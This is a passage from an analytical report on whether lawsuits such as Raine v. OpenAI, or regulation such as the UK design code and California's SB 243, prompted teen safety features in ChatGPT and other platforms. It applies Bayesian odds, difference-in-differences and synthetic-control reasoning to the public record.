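The calculation also leaves out anything besides the suit that could have hurried OpenAI. If officials would have hurried the launch in half of the cases where the suit had no effect, and this would have made a launch within 34 days 50% likely, the average chance of such a launch without an effect from the suit is (10% + 50%)/2, which is again 30%. The claim that some kind of pressure brought the launch forward is therefore better supported than the claim that the Raines' lawsuit did.

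| Claim | Prior odds | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Posterior odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suit created the controls | 1 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 to 8 | 27% |
| | 1 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| | 3 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| The suit brought the launch forward | 1 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| | 1 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
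| | 1 to 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

All of these inputs are reasonable, yet they can put the probability of either claim above or below 50%. In every row, OpenAI's statement about earlier work makes it less likely that the suit created the controls, and the quick launch makes it more likely that the suit sped them up.

These calculations leave out OpenAI's statement on 26 August that it was speaking sooner than planned. The statement is close to conclusive evidence that OpenAI changed its plans, because a company would rarely announce such a change if it hadn't made one. But the plan it changed was for publishing a blog post, so the effect on the launch would have been indirect. OpenAI had promised the controls "soon", and then within a month, and it would have looked bad if they had slipped to the spring.

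OpenAI also attributed the change to "cases" rather than to a lawsuit. Axios lists other cases from those weeks, including one described in a New York Times essay by a woman whose 29-year-old daughter had asked ChatGPT for help with a suicide note. That essay would have appeared even if the Raines had not sued.

OpenAI's posts of 26 August and 2 September have the same message, and OpenAI wrote them within a week of each other as a defendant in the same lawsuit, so they are much closer to one piece of evidence than two. Multiplying the odds again for each post would therefore overstate the evidence. Three independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds would multiply them by eight, but if the second and third repeat the first, the odds should only double.

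### Did the suit shape the controls?

When a lawsuit asks for specific changes, researchers can compare them with the product. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) asks the court to order eight measures.

| What the Raines asked for | What OpenAI launched on 29 September |
|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification | Nothing yet; OpenAI said it was building a system to predict age |
| Parental consent and parental controls for all minors | Optional controls, for teenagers who link their account to a parent's |
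| Mandatory reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts | Alerts to linked parents, after staff review, if there are signs of acute distress |
| An automatic end to conversations about self-harm methods; refusals that users cannot get around; warnings about dependency; limits on marketing to minors; quarterly independent audits | None of these |

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines filed their lawsuit, so the controls are weak evidence that the lawsuit influenced the company. OpenAI could have taken the idea from the complaint only if it had known beforehand what the family would ask for.

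The distress alerts are better evidence that the suit had an effect. On 26 August OpenAI was still "exploring" whether teenagers could name an emergency contact. Its 2 September plan included automatic alerts to parents, a week after the Raines asked for something similar. This sequence might be 80% likely if the suit led OpenAI to add alerts. It might be 40% likely if the suit did not, since OpenAI was also consulting doctors and youth experts, who could have suggested alerts themselves. If we started at even odds that the suit led to the alerts, the odds would now be 2 to 1. The ratio should not be much higher, because companies don't always announce features in the order they design them.

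The launch also let parents set quiet hours, turn off voice mode and remove image generation, none of which the Raines had asked the court to order. It reduced sexual and romantic role-play on linked accounts too. That change matches the letter from the 44 attorneys general much better than the Raines' complaint, which is about suicide and emotional dependency.

The rule that most closely matches the lawsuit was in the plans for teenagers that OpenAI announced in September. According to a column in HeraldNet, ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with young users even if they said they were writing a story. Matthew Raine wrote that ChatGPT had stopped warning Adam when he said he was working on a fictional character. People had used fiction to get around chatbots' rules long before 2025, so OpenAI had other reasons to close this gap. But the rule also stops teenagers who really are writing a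 story, and a death linked to the gap would make that drawback easier to accept. The rule covered only young users, though Meetali Jain, one of the family's lawyers, told the columnist that ChatGPT should never give suicide instructions to anyone, including adults.

### Two readings of the same record

The Raines and their lawyers criticised the changes rather than presenting them as a victory. Edelson called the plan of 2 September "vague promises to do better", according to Euronews (2025), and said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, should either declare ChatGPT safe or withdraw it. In *Written Testimony*, Matthew Raine (2025) complained that OpenAI wanted 120 days to improve its safeguards, although press reports said it had cut months of safety tests for GPT-4o to a week. In his written answers that October, he called the new safeguards "limited" and cited a Washington Post columnist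 who had got around the parental controls within minutes.

The Raines' lawyers had a reason to play down the controls. They were asking a court to order stronger ones, and a judge who thought OpenAI had already solved the problem would be less likely to agree. The lawyers may well be right that the controls were late and weak, but we can't infer from this why OpenAI launched them.

OpenAI described the same changes as part of continuing work, which it said on 2 September was "already" under way. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses safety features first and the lawsuits under a separate heading, where the company promises to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". As a defendant, OpenAI has legal reasons to present its safety work as separate from the lawsuits. The promise also concerns future work, so OpenAI could keep it even if the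 suit had brought forward the September 2025 launch.

The two readings are compatible. The family and the company mainly disagree about fault, specifically whether ChatGPT should have had such protections before Adam used it.

OpenAI's internal planning record, as it stood the day before the company learned that the Raines might sue, would settle most of the causal question. Software teams usually keep such records in a system that dates every edit. If the record had no entry for parental controls, the suit is much more likely to have prompted them. If it listed a launch in late September, the suit probably did not affect the timing. If it listed March 2026, the suit or something else in those weeks moved the launch up by about six months. If the planned features did not include distress alerts, OpenAI added them after that day.

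To pick the right version of the record, a researcher would also need to know when OpenAI first heard from the family or its lawyers.

Such records could still become public. Two days after the Senate hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI and four other companies for all their communications about chatbot policies (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). The families' lawyers can also request the records. A California court has grouped mental health cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, and the planning records for parental controls could be relevant to several of them.

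### What happened to the other promises

OpenAI's post of 26 August also described features that the Raines had not asked for, whose progress offers a rough comparison. For example, OpenAI said it was considering letting users choose a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could reach in severe cases. On 27 February 2026, 185 days later, it said a version for adults was coming "soon". The parental controls, which the Raines had asked for, launched 34 days after the post.

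This comparison is another piece of weak evidence that the lawsuit affected which features OpenAI finished first. OpenAI had promised the parental controls and was only "exploring" the contacts, so the controls may have been further along already. Messaging a third party about an adult's mental health also raises harder privacy questions than messaging a parent about a child's.

Age prediction is a clearer case of OpenAI choosing a different measure from the one the family wanted. The Raines had asked for mandatory age verification, which normally requires users to prove their age. OpenAI built a system that estimates users' ages and moves those it estimates to be under 18 into the teen version, whatever birthday they gave. This approach may have appealed to OpenAI because it is less trouble for adults. If the suit influenced age prediction, it pushed OpenAI to identify minors but did not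 determine how.

### ChatGPT for Teens and the firearms limits

By the time OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, the Raines' suit was one of many pressures. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) lists several from that year. In April, seven families sued over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, alleging that the shooter had long conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence. Florida sued in June. The week before the announcement, a Massachusetts prosecutor charged a 17-year-old, who had talked to ChatGPT about killing his family, with murdering his mother and brother. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that in August a New Mexico court also ordered Meta to improve its protections for teenagers, including those for chatbots.

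Jain took the launch as a "clear indication" that OpenAI felt "mounting public pressure", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI credited its own earlier work, including the parental controls. But if the lawsuit led OpenAI to release those controls sooner, some of that earlier work also resulted from the lawsuit. As new features build on earlier ones, it becomes harder to separate the effect of public pressure from that of OpenAI's own work.

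The features reveal little about why they were added. They include a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, a "Study Hours" setting, and a warning before a teenager uploads a private image. A company could have added these in response to a lawsuit, to please schools before the new term, or because a product manager thought they were good ideas.

More lawsuits make it harder to credit any one of them. Suppose OpenAI faces 20 similar suits and launches a safeguard. Any 19 of the suits would probably have had the same effect. If the launch was 60% likely with one suit's influence and 55% likely without it, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. The suits may have caused the launch together, even though the launch is only weak evidence that any single suit influenced it.

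The number of suits can also exaggerate how many separate pressures a company faces. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 coordinated their actions, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. OpenAI's managers had eight cases to defend, but a researcher who counted them as eight independent events would overstate the evidence. That same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which also represents the Raines, announced three private suits together, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Counting those as three independent events would also overstate the evidence.

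General claims that lawsuits prompt safeguards may become easier to test, however, because the suits now concern different harms. When nearly every complaint was about suicide, a new suicide safeguard could have been a response to any of them or to none. Now that some suits are about shootings, researchers can check whether safeguards against violence follow suits about violence and safeguards against self-harm follow suits about suicide. If OpenAI were only following its own plan, there would be no reason for the subjects to match.

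The latest example is a limit on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about guns. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reported on 1 November that the restrictions apply even if a question "appears harmless". Such a broad rule will presumably frustrate some teenagers who hunt or have history homework, so OpenAI must have thought it had a strong reason. Because the rule is about guns, the shootings and the suits and criticism that followed them seem a likelier cause than the Raines' case. The Tumbler Ridge families had sued more than six months earlier, and Florida had since accused ChatGPT of helping mass shooters, but the public record doesn't show which of these, if any, led to the rule.

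## Could regulation explain the same launches?

Companies often face new laws and new lawsuits at the same time, so a launch that looks like a response to a lawsuit may have been made to comply with a law. The closest published attempts to explain a whole class of safety launches are two studies of regulation by Steve Wood for the Digital Futures for Children centre, which the London School of Economics runs with the charity 5Rights Foundation. In the first, from 2024, Wood credits laws with many of the changes that social media companies made for children. In the second, from 2026, he extends the work to AI chatbots and is much less certain about what drove the changes companies made to them.

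### The peak of 2021

For the 2024 study, Wood searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for terms such as "children", "safety" and "privacy", and looked for press reports of other changes. He dated each change and sorted it into one of four types. "By default" changes protect children automatically, for example by setting new accounts to private. Tools, such as parental controls, work only if someone turns them on. Information includes clearer privacy notices, and support includes ways to report abuse. He also noted whether each announcement cited a law.

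Of the 128 changes listed from 2017 to early 2024, 63 apply by default, 37 are tools, 21 are information and seven are support. Forty-two date from 2021, when the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code took full effect, compared with an average of about 14 a year in the rest of the period. By-default changes, which the code specifically calls for, rose most steeply.

| Period | By-default changes | Average per year |
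|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 12 | 3 |
| 2021 | 25 | 25 |
| 2022–early 2024 | 26 | about 12 |

The companies announced 21 of the 25 changes from 2021 in the summer or early autumn, around the code's deadline of 2 September.

Wood calls the design "descriptive and correlational", so it can show that laws and changes coincided but not that one caused the other. He still thinks it reasonable to conclude that regulation is driving many important changes at the companies. He is not a neutral judge, because he used to be a deputy commissioner at the regulator that wrote the code, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), and the chair of 5Rights, Beeban Kidron, championed the code. But his report links to the announcement of every change, so sceptics can check the counts.

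### Was it the code?

The time of year can't explain this peak, although companies often release tools for teenagers before the school year starts. The four companies made only 12 by-default changes in the four years before 2021, an average of at most three per summer, compared with 21 in 2021.

The peak contains fewer separate decisions than changes, because Wood counted each change in an announcement separately. Older changes are also harder to find, because companies delete and rewrite web pages. The early years may therefore have had more changes than Wood counted, but that would not explain why the count is higher for 2021 than for 2022 or 2023.

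After 2021, by-default changes continued at nearly four times their old rate, without the dip we would expect if the code had only brought planned changes forward. New European and British laws probably helped keep the rate up, so we can't tell how many of the later changes the code caused.

The announcements do little to show whether regulation prompted the launches. They refer to legislation only five times, four times to the EU's Digital Services Act and once to an EU directive on audiovisual media. None cited the British code, although Google told Parliament that it had added protections to comply with the code. Wood also asked the companies by letter for their legal reasons, but only eight of the 50 replied.

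Wood suggests that companies avoid crediting laws because that could encourage more laws. He infers that regulation's impact is probably much greater than he could show. This inference goes too far, because companies' silence about laws isn't evidence either way, and neither is Character.AI's silence about its lawsuits. Wood's better reason for thinking the list is incomplete is that his team heard about major changes that companies had never announced.

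A feature that matches the wording of a law is stronger evidence, especially when the shared detail is unusual. Many people could have thought of making teenagers' accounts private without reading a British code. But the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, and in 2023 both TikTok and Snap let users turn off personalisation. Personalised feeds keep people on these apps, so it's hard to see why both companies would have made them optional that year without the law.

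A law's wording can also match a feature because lawmakers copied the companies. Wood notes that some companies make changes early to influence what regulators will come to expect. A match is therefore evidence that regulation led to the feature only if the wording is older. This is true of the British code and the changes of summer 2021, because the code's text had been public since 2020.

Other pressures in the same year could also explain the changes, unless the changes came first. On 14 September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing leaked Facebook research, including findings on how Instagram affected teenage girls. A change that Meta announced that October could have been a response to the leak, the code or both. Instagram made new accounts private for under-16s in July, so the leak can't explain that change unless Facebook knew two months ahead that it was coming. Counting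 how many of the 21 changes were announced after 14 September would show the most that the leak could explain.

The causes of some later changes are harder to tell from timing. In January 2024 Instagram changed teenagers' default settings so that they couldn't receive messages from people they weren't connected to. Wood presents this as part of a flurry of changes after legislators settled the scope of the Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. But 42 American attorneys general had sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), and a Senate committee questioned the company about child safety that same month. Any of these could have prompted the change.

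### The 2026 study and AI chatbots

The second study, 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), recorded 108 changes between 2024 and 2026 across 70 platforms, including AI chatbots and games. Only five platforms replied to its requests for information, and several large ones said they lacked the resources.

At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat, tools had overtaken by-default changes as the largest category, and parental controls were the most common tool. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that these companies had already built their default protections and moved on to tools, which are easier to announce. The 5Rights Foundation, in *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children*, blames weak enforcement, which it says has let large companies shift responsibility to families.

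Parental controls are harder to attribute to law than default settings are. The British code does not require them and the Online Safety Act does not mention them directly, as Wood found in the first study. The Digital Services Act lists them as one way to reduce risk. Companies may have added them as an easy way to look compliant, but the wording of these laws is not good evidence that they did, or that British rules produced the parental controls on ChatGPT.

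Age checks are easier to attribute to regulation because many platforms give the Online Safety Act as their reason. Companies may be more willing to cite a law for age checks than in the 2021 announcements because these checks annoy adult users, and blaming the law deflects some of that annoyance.

According to the second study, it is unclear what drove recent changes at AI platforms, but US court cases about child suicides and chatbots may have contributed, along with enacted or proposed state laws, as Posos Devrani reports. LSE's press release more confidently describes regulation as "likely" to be driving new measures at a range of services, including AI platforms.

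British law better fits the cautious explanation, that companies may have added safeguards because they expected regulation. Some standalone chatbots may fall outside the Online Safety Act because they are neither search engines nor services on which users share content with each other. The regulator had also not updated the design code for AI. In February 2026 the British government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the act's rules on illegal content, according to UTS (2026). Before such a change, providers outside the act would have had no duty under it to add safeguards.

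### Laws that follow incidents

American legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Some of these bills responded to the same harms that led families to sue. In California, for example, Senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year pause on AI-enabled toys after incidents in which chatbots allegedly contributed to suicide, violence or the manipulation of children (Benesch, 2026).

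Whether a researcher should subtract the effect of a law therefore depends on where the law came from.

| Relationship | Example | How to treat the law |
|---|---|---|
| An incident led to the law, which led to the feature (mediator) | A law that legislators pass because of a chatbot-related death | Include its effect in the incident's effect |
| The law would have passed without the incident | The UK design code, which is older than ChatGPT | Subtract its effect as a rival explanation |
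| The law led to both lawsuits and features (confounder) | California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots and lets people sue over them | Compare companies that the law covers equally |

Treating a mediator as a rival explanation can hide most of an incident's effect. Imagine a group of states in which companies can launch a feature separately. A serious incident raises the chance that a state passes a law from 10% to 60%. Companies add the feature in 80% of states with a law. In states without one, they add it 30% of the time after an incident and 20% of the time otherwise. The chance of the feature after an incident is

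(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 60%,

and the chance without an incident is

(0.1 × 0.8) + (0.9 × 0.2) = 26%.

The incident therefore raises the chance that the feature launches by 34 percentage points. A researcher who controlled for regulation by comparing only states with the same legal position would find an effect of just 10 points in states without a law and no effect in states with one.

The 10 points are an estimate of how much the incident would have changed without any new law, which is closer to the effect of commercial pressure. But the estimate could be wrong, because states that suffer an incident and still pass no law may be unusual. For instance, they may have few organised parents, so companies there would feel less pressure than companies elsewhere, and the comparison would understate the effect of pressure.

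Growth in the use of chatbots encourages both new laws and lawsuits. *AI Chatbot Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Botts, lists 78 state bills and 58 lawsuits. When bills and lawsuits accumulate together, a chart of launches against lawsuits will look much like a chart of launches against bills.

### When either cause would have been enough

In early 2026, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop the creation of sexualised deepfakes with its chatbot Grok, and a class action accused the company of launching Grok with minimal safeguards, according to Benesch. Suppose that either the order or the lawsuit alone would have led xAI to restrict its image tools. The restriction would then have happened without either one of them, so the simple counterfactual test implies that neither caused it, even though there would have been no restriction with neither the order nor the lawsuit.

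Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is like the example of Suzy and Billy, except that both rocks hit the bottle together instead of Suzy's hitting it first.

To write this in symbols, let *Y*(*s*, *r*) be 1 if the company launches the feature and 0 if it doesn't, where *s* records whether there is a private suit and *r* whether there is regulation. With overdetermination,

*Y*(1, 1) = *Y*(1, 0) = *Y*(0, 1) = 1, but *Y*(0, 0) = 0.

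The feature would have launched with either the suit or the regulation alone, and would not have launched if both had been absent. The suit and the regulation together caused the feature, but there is no correct way to assign each a percentage of the credit.

To judge whether a law is necessary, a legislator needs to know *Y*(1, 0), the outcome with suits and no law. If it is 1, the law adds nothing while the suits continue, but it could matter if they stopped. For example, a settlement might end the pressure from a suit while the law remained in force.

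When two causes would each have been enough to produce a feature, its timing and form can often separate their effects. If a law sets a deadline of 1 January and a lawsuit leads the company to launch in November, the lawsuit explains why the feature arrived two months early. If the launch also includes a setting that only the law requires, the law explains that setting.

The Tumbler Ridge families' lawsuits and the states' accusations about violence might each have been enough to make OpenAI limit what ChatGPT tells teenagers about guns. Evidence that OpenAI would have acted without the lawsuits would therefore not show that the lawsuits were unimportant.

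### When the state is the plaintiff

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and British Columbia in September. Eight more American states followed on 14 October, including Arizona, whose Attorney General's Office confirmed the suit in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Texas sued on 23 October.

These suits combine features of litigation and regulation. The eight states want both financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (Scripps News, 2026). *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation. Texas also wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and appoint an expert who would have to approve new models before release, which is normally a regulator's job.

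The main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix. A law against deceiving consumers does not require parental controls, since OpenAI could obey it either by making ChatGPT safer or by making more modest claims. A court order would make safeguards a legal duty, but if OpenAI adds them before any order, fear of penalties or bad publicity explains the choice better than a legal requirement does.

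A dataset should therefore record state suits separately, with the date of filing and the date of any order. Researchers can then check whether their conclusions change when they count the suits as commercial pressure instead of regulation.

State suits are also less closely tied to incidents than private suits. A family sues after suffering harm, whereas an attorney general has more freedom to choose when to sue. Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, was in a close race for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) points out that OpenAI also competes with Elon Musk, whose money was supporting Paxton's campaign. The allegations may still be true, but if politics affected the suit's timing, the suit was partly a separate source of pressure and not just a step between an incident and OpenAI's response.

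The October suits cannot explain ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced that August, unless the company knew they were coming. Florida's suit came early enough to have influenced the launch. OpenAI responded to the eight states by pointing to existing protections, including parental controls and break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*.

Meta's settlement of August 2026 shows how a state lawsuit can turn into regulation. Meta agreed with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories to pay up to $17.1 billion and accept binding limits on teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. The limits include a two-hour daily cap and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The agreement needed a judge's approval. It requires an independent auditor to check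 that the changes are in place and working, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*.

The settlement could also affect companies outside the case. Meta would pay more than $17 billion if Google and TikTok made certain similar changes, but less than $13 billion if they did not, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*. The states therefore have a financial reason to press Google and TikTok to make those changes. If TikTok later adopts a two-hour limit, a researcher who looks only at suits against TikTok could miss that the Meta settlement led to it.

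### Four ways to tell law from pressure

#### Where the feature launches

A launch that covers only the regulated region is good evidence that the law influenced it, because legal duties usually apply only within that region, while news of a child's death spreads more widely. The gaming site Poki adopted stricter privacy settings only in the UK, where the design code applies. Wood also found that Pinterest stopped targeted advertising to teenagers in the UK and EU, and that Roblox stopped advertisers in Europe from targeting teenagers by gender.

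A worldwide launch is much weaker evidence about whether a law was the reason, because a company complying with a regional law may find it simpler to maintain one version of its product. Suppose that 30% of companies limit a feature to the regulated region when they add it because of a law, and 2% do so when they add it for other reasons. A limited launch then multiplies the odds that the law was the reason by 15. A worldwide launch multiplies them by only 0.7/0.98, or about 0.71. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's parental controls without a regional limit, which is weak evidence against a legal cause.

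A safety feature launched only in some regions may still be a response to pressure from a charity or a lawsuit. Poki made its changes after the charity 5Rights approached it with evidence that it was breaking the code, and the two then held eight months of discussions. The law gave Poki a reason to take the charity seriously. Meta says its new limits will apply only in participating states and territories, but the limits exist because those states sued.

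Researchers often can't run this test because companies don't say where a change applies. Wood recommends requiring companies to confirm this for every change.

#### Whether launches bunch at deadlines

Compliance costs money, so a company that acts only because of a law has a reason to wait until shortly before the deadline. Launches that respond to incidents should follow the incidents, whose dates don't depend on legal deadlines. The 21 default changes around September 2021 fit the pattern expected from regulation.

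California's companion chatbot law could help show whether regulation prompts companies to launch safety features. From 1 July 2027, operators must send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. If in spring 2027 companies improve their systems for recording users' suicidal crises, after a winter with few new incidents, lawsuits or customer demands, the reporting duty will be a likely cause.

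Launches well before a deadline are harder to classify. The company may be responding to an incident or trying to show legislators that a strict law is unnecessary. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's parental controls two weeks before California's governor signed the law, and either motive could explain that launch.

#### Whether the feature exceeds the law

A law can explain why a company meets the legal minimum, but not why it goes further. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors 16 days after the governor signed SB 243. The law requires safeguards for minors who use companion chatbots but does not ban minors from using them, so it cannot fully explain the company's decision. A bill in the Senate that would have banned such chats might have contributed.

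Regulation is a less clear explanation for the break reminders in ChatGPT for Teens. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take a break at least every three hours. OpenAI's reminder appears after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, so it can come well before the law would require one. OpenAI might have taken the three-hour period from the law and the 90 minutes from somewhere else, but a designer could easily have chosen three hours independently because it is a round number.

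Doing more than the law requires can also be the easiest way to comply. Poki avoided having to check users' ages by giving adults in the UK the same privacy settings as children, which the code did not require. A company may also leave a margin for error, especially if the law is vague. A researcher should check whether the extra protection made compliance easier or less risky before treating it as evidence of pressure from incidents, lawsuits or customers.

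#### What happens where there are suits but no law

The most direct way to learn whether lawsuits are enough to make companies launch safety features is to study places that have lawsuits but no relevant law. Comparing American states rarely works, because companies usually launch features nationwide. If one state's law leads to a new setting, families in states without such a law may get it too, and it will look as though the launch there didn't depend on a law.

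Comparing products can work better, since a law may cover one kind of chatbot but not another. For example, many of the 2026 bills exclude customer service chatbots. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) notes that the boundaries are often unclear, because the same chatbot may answer questions about an order and then talk about anything else. A cautious company might therefore follow a law that does not apply to it.

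The British plan to extend the Online Safety Act allows a comparison of chatbot safeguards over time. Makers of standalone chatbots have faced lawsuits in the US while their legal duties in the UK remained uncertain. If they add many safeguards for British users just before new duties begin, the lawsuits were probably not enough to produce those safeguards. If they add almost none because they already meet the new requirements, the law was probably not needed to produce the existing safeguards, though it would still make them harder to withdraw.

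## Do companies that are sued change more than companies that are not?

The available data can't yet show whether AI companies that are sued change more than their rivals. A sued company may add safety features for reasons that affect every AI company, such as better technology, new laws and public worry about chatbots. Comparing it with companies that haven't been sued can help separate the lawsuit's effect from these other causes, but only a handful of companies make widely used chatbots, they watch each other closely, and they aren't sued at random. Economists have better evidence from other industries, and it suggests that lawsuits can make products safer but can also make companies hold products back.

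### Subtracting the rival's change

Suppose a company has 2 safety features before a family sues it and 8 a year later. Over the same year, a rival that nobody has sued goes from 2 to 5. The sued company added six features and the rival added three. If the sued company would also have added three without the suit, the other three are the suit's effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one change from another:

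estimated effect = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) − (*U*₂ − *U*₁) = (8 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 3.

Here *S* is the number of features at the sued company, *U* is the number at the unsued one, and 1 and 2 mean before and after the suit.

The method assumes that, without the suit, both companies would have added the same number of features, even if they started with different numbers. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the two companies added features at the same rate in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable but not proven, since the sued company might have been about to speed up anyway.

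The answer can also depend on whether we expect that, without the lawsuit, both companies would have added the same number of features or increased their features at the same rate. Suppose the sued company had gone from 4 features to 10, while the rival still went from 2 to 5. Subtracting the rival's increase from the sued company's again gives an effect of three features. But both companies ended with 2.5 times as many features as they started with, so a researcher who expected equal growth rates would find no effect.

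The method also assumes that the suit had no effect on the rival. Suppose the rival added two of its three new features because its managers worried that they would be sued next. Without the suit, the rival would have gone from 2 features to 3. If the sued company would also have added one, the suit caused 6 − 1 = 5 of its new features. With the rival's two, the suit led to seven extra features, but the comparison found only three.

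A lawsuit can also reduce the number of safety features at companies that were not sued, an effect called a spillover. For example, a rival might drop a planned safeguard to attract users who dislike the sued company's new restrictions. Comparing the two companies would then overstate the lawsuit's effect on the sued company. If the sued company added six features and the rival would have added four without the suit, the true effect is two, but the comparison would show a larger effect because the rival added fewer than four.

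### Meta's new rules in August 2025

Meta and OpenAI both changed their plans for teenagers around the end of August 2025. On 14 August, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*). The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August. On 29 August, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid flirting with minors or discussing self-harm and suicide with them, and was temporarily limiting minors' access to some AI characters (Reuters, 2025). OpenAI published its plan for parental controls on 2 September.

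A researcher who counted OpenAI as sued and Meta as not sued would find almost no difference between them, because both companies announced several protections within a week of each other. The lawsuit may have had no effect, or it may have affected both companies. It is also possible that the Reuters report affected Meta about as much as the lawsuit affected OpenAI.

Meta's limits on flirting match the Reuters report, published 15 days earlier, and its limits on discussing suicide match the Raines' lawsuit, filed only three days earlier. That is some evidence of a spillover. However, the rules also covered eating disorders, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025), so Meta may have been working through a general list of sensitive subjects. Meta had also received bad publicity before the Reuters report in August.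 *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that The Wall Street Journal had reported in April on explicitly sexual conversations between Meta's chatbots and users who said they were minors.

The two companies also faced some of the same pressures, such as the letter from the 44 attorneys general. A shared pressure doesn't bias the comparison if it affects both companies equally, but the letter probably didn't, because it was mainly about Meta. If it led Meta, the company that wasn't sued, to change more than it otherwise would have, it made the lawsuit's effect look smaller.

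In a similar case that October, Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) covered both companies' new safeguards a day after two senators proposed banning chatbots for young users. Families had already sued both companies, so comparing the two would not show the effect of being sued.

Spillovers can also take months. In July 2026 Meta announced that it would tell parents if their child discussed self-harm with its chatbot, "following OpenAI's lead", in the words of Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026). OpenAI had launched its alerts nearly ten months earlier. If the Raines' lawsuit led to OpenAI's alerts and Meta copied them, comparing the two companies in December 2025 would show an effect. Comparing them in August 2026 would show none, even though the lawsuit would by then have affected both.

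Companies can watch what their rivals do, and campaigners can press them to match it. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. After Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation cited the ban in *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* to argue that those three companies should restrict minors' access.

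### A weighted comparison company

When no single rival resembles the sued company, researchers can compare it with a weighted average of several rivals, a method called synthetic control. They choose the weights so that the average matches the sued company's record before the lawsuit, then use the same weights to estimate what the company would have done afterward if it had not been sued.

Suppose a company had 2 safety features in 2023 and 5 in 2024, and a family sued it at the start of 2025. Neither of its two rivals had similar counts, but a weighted average of 75% rival A and 25% rival B matches the company's counts exactly in both years.

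| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Rival B | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 75% of A plus 25% of B | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Sued company | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The mixture has 7 features in 2025 and the sued company has 10, so the estimated effect is again three.

A close match over many years would be good evidence that the mixture is a fair comparison, but chatbots have had safeguards for teenagers for only a few years. With five rivals and only two earlier counts to match, many sets of weights may fit perfectly, and each could give a different answer for 2025.

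The weights normally can't be negative and have to add up to 100%, so the mixture falls somewhere between the lowest and highest rival. If the sued company has more teenage users than any rival, no mixture of them can match it. Synthetic control also doesn't remove spillovers. If both rivals responded to the lawsuit, the mixture includes their responses.

#### Too few companies

Suppose a family has sued one of six companies. To see whether the estimated effect could be due to chance, a researcher can repeat the calculation for each of the other five as if it had been the one sued. This is a permutation test, like shifting the dates of a series of incidents, except that it reassigns the lawsuit to different companies.

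If the lawsuit had no effect and was equally likely to target any of the six companies, the sued company would have the largest estimate one time in six. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the sued company added a hundred features and the others added none. To reach 0.05 with one sued company, the researcher would need at least 20 companies in total.

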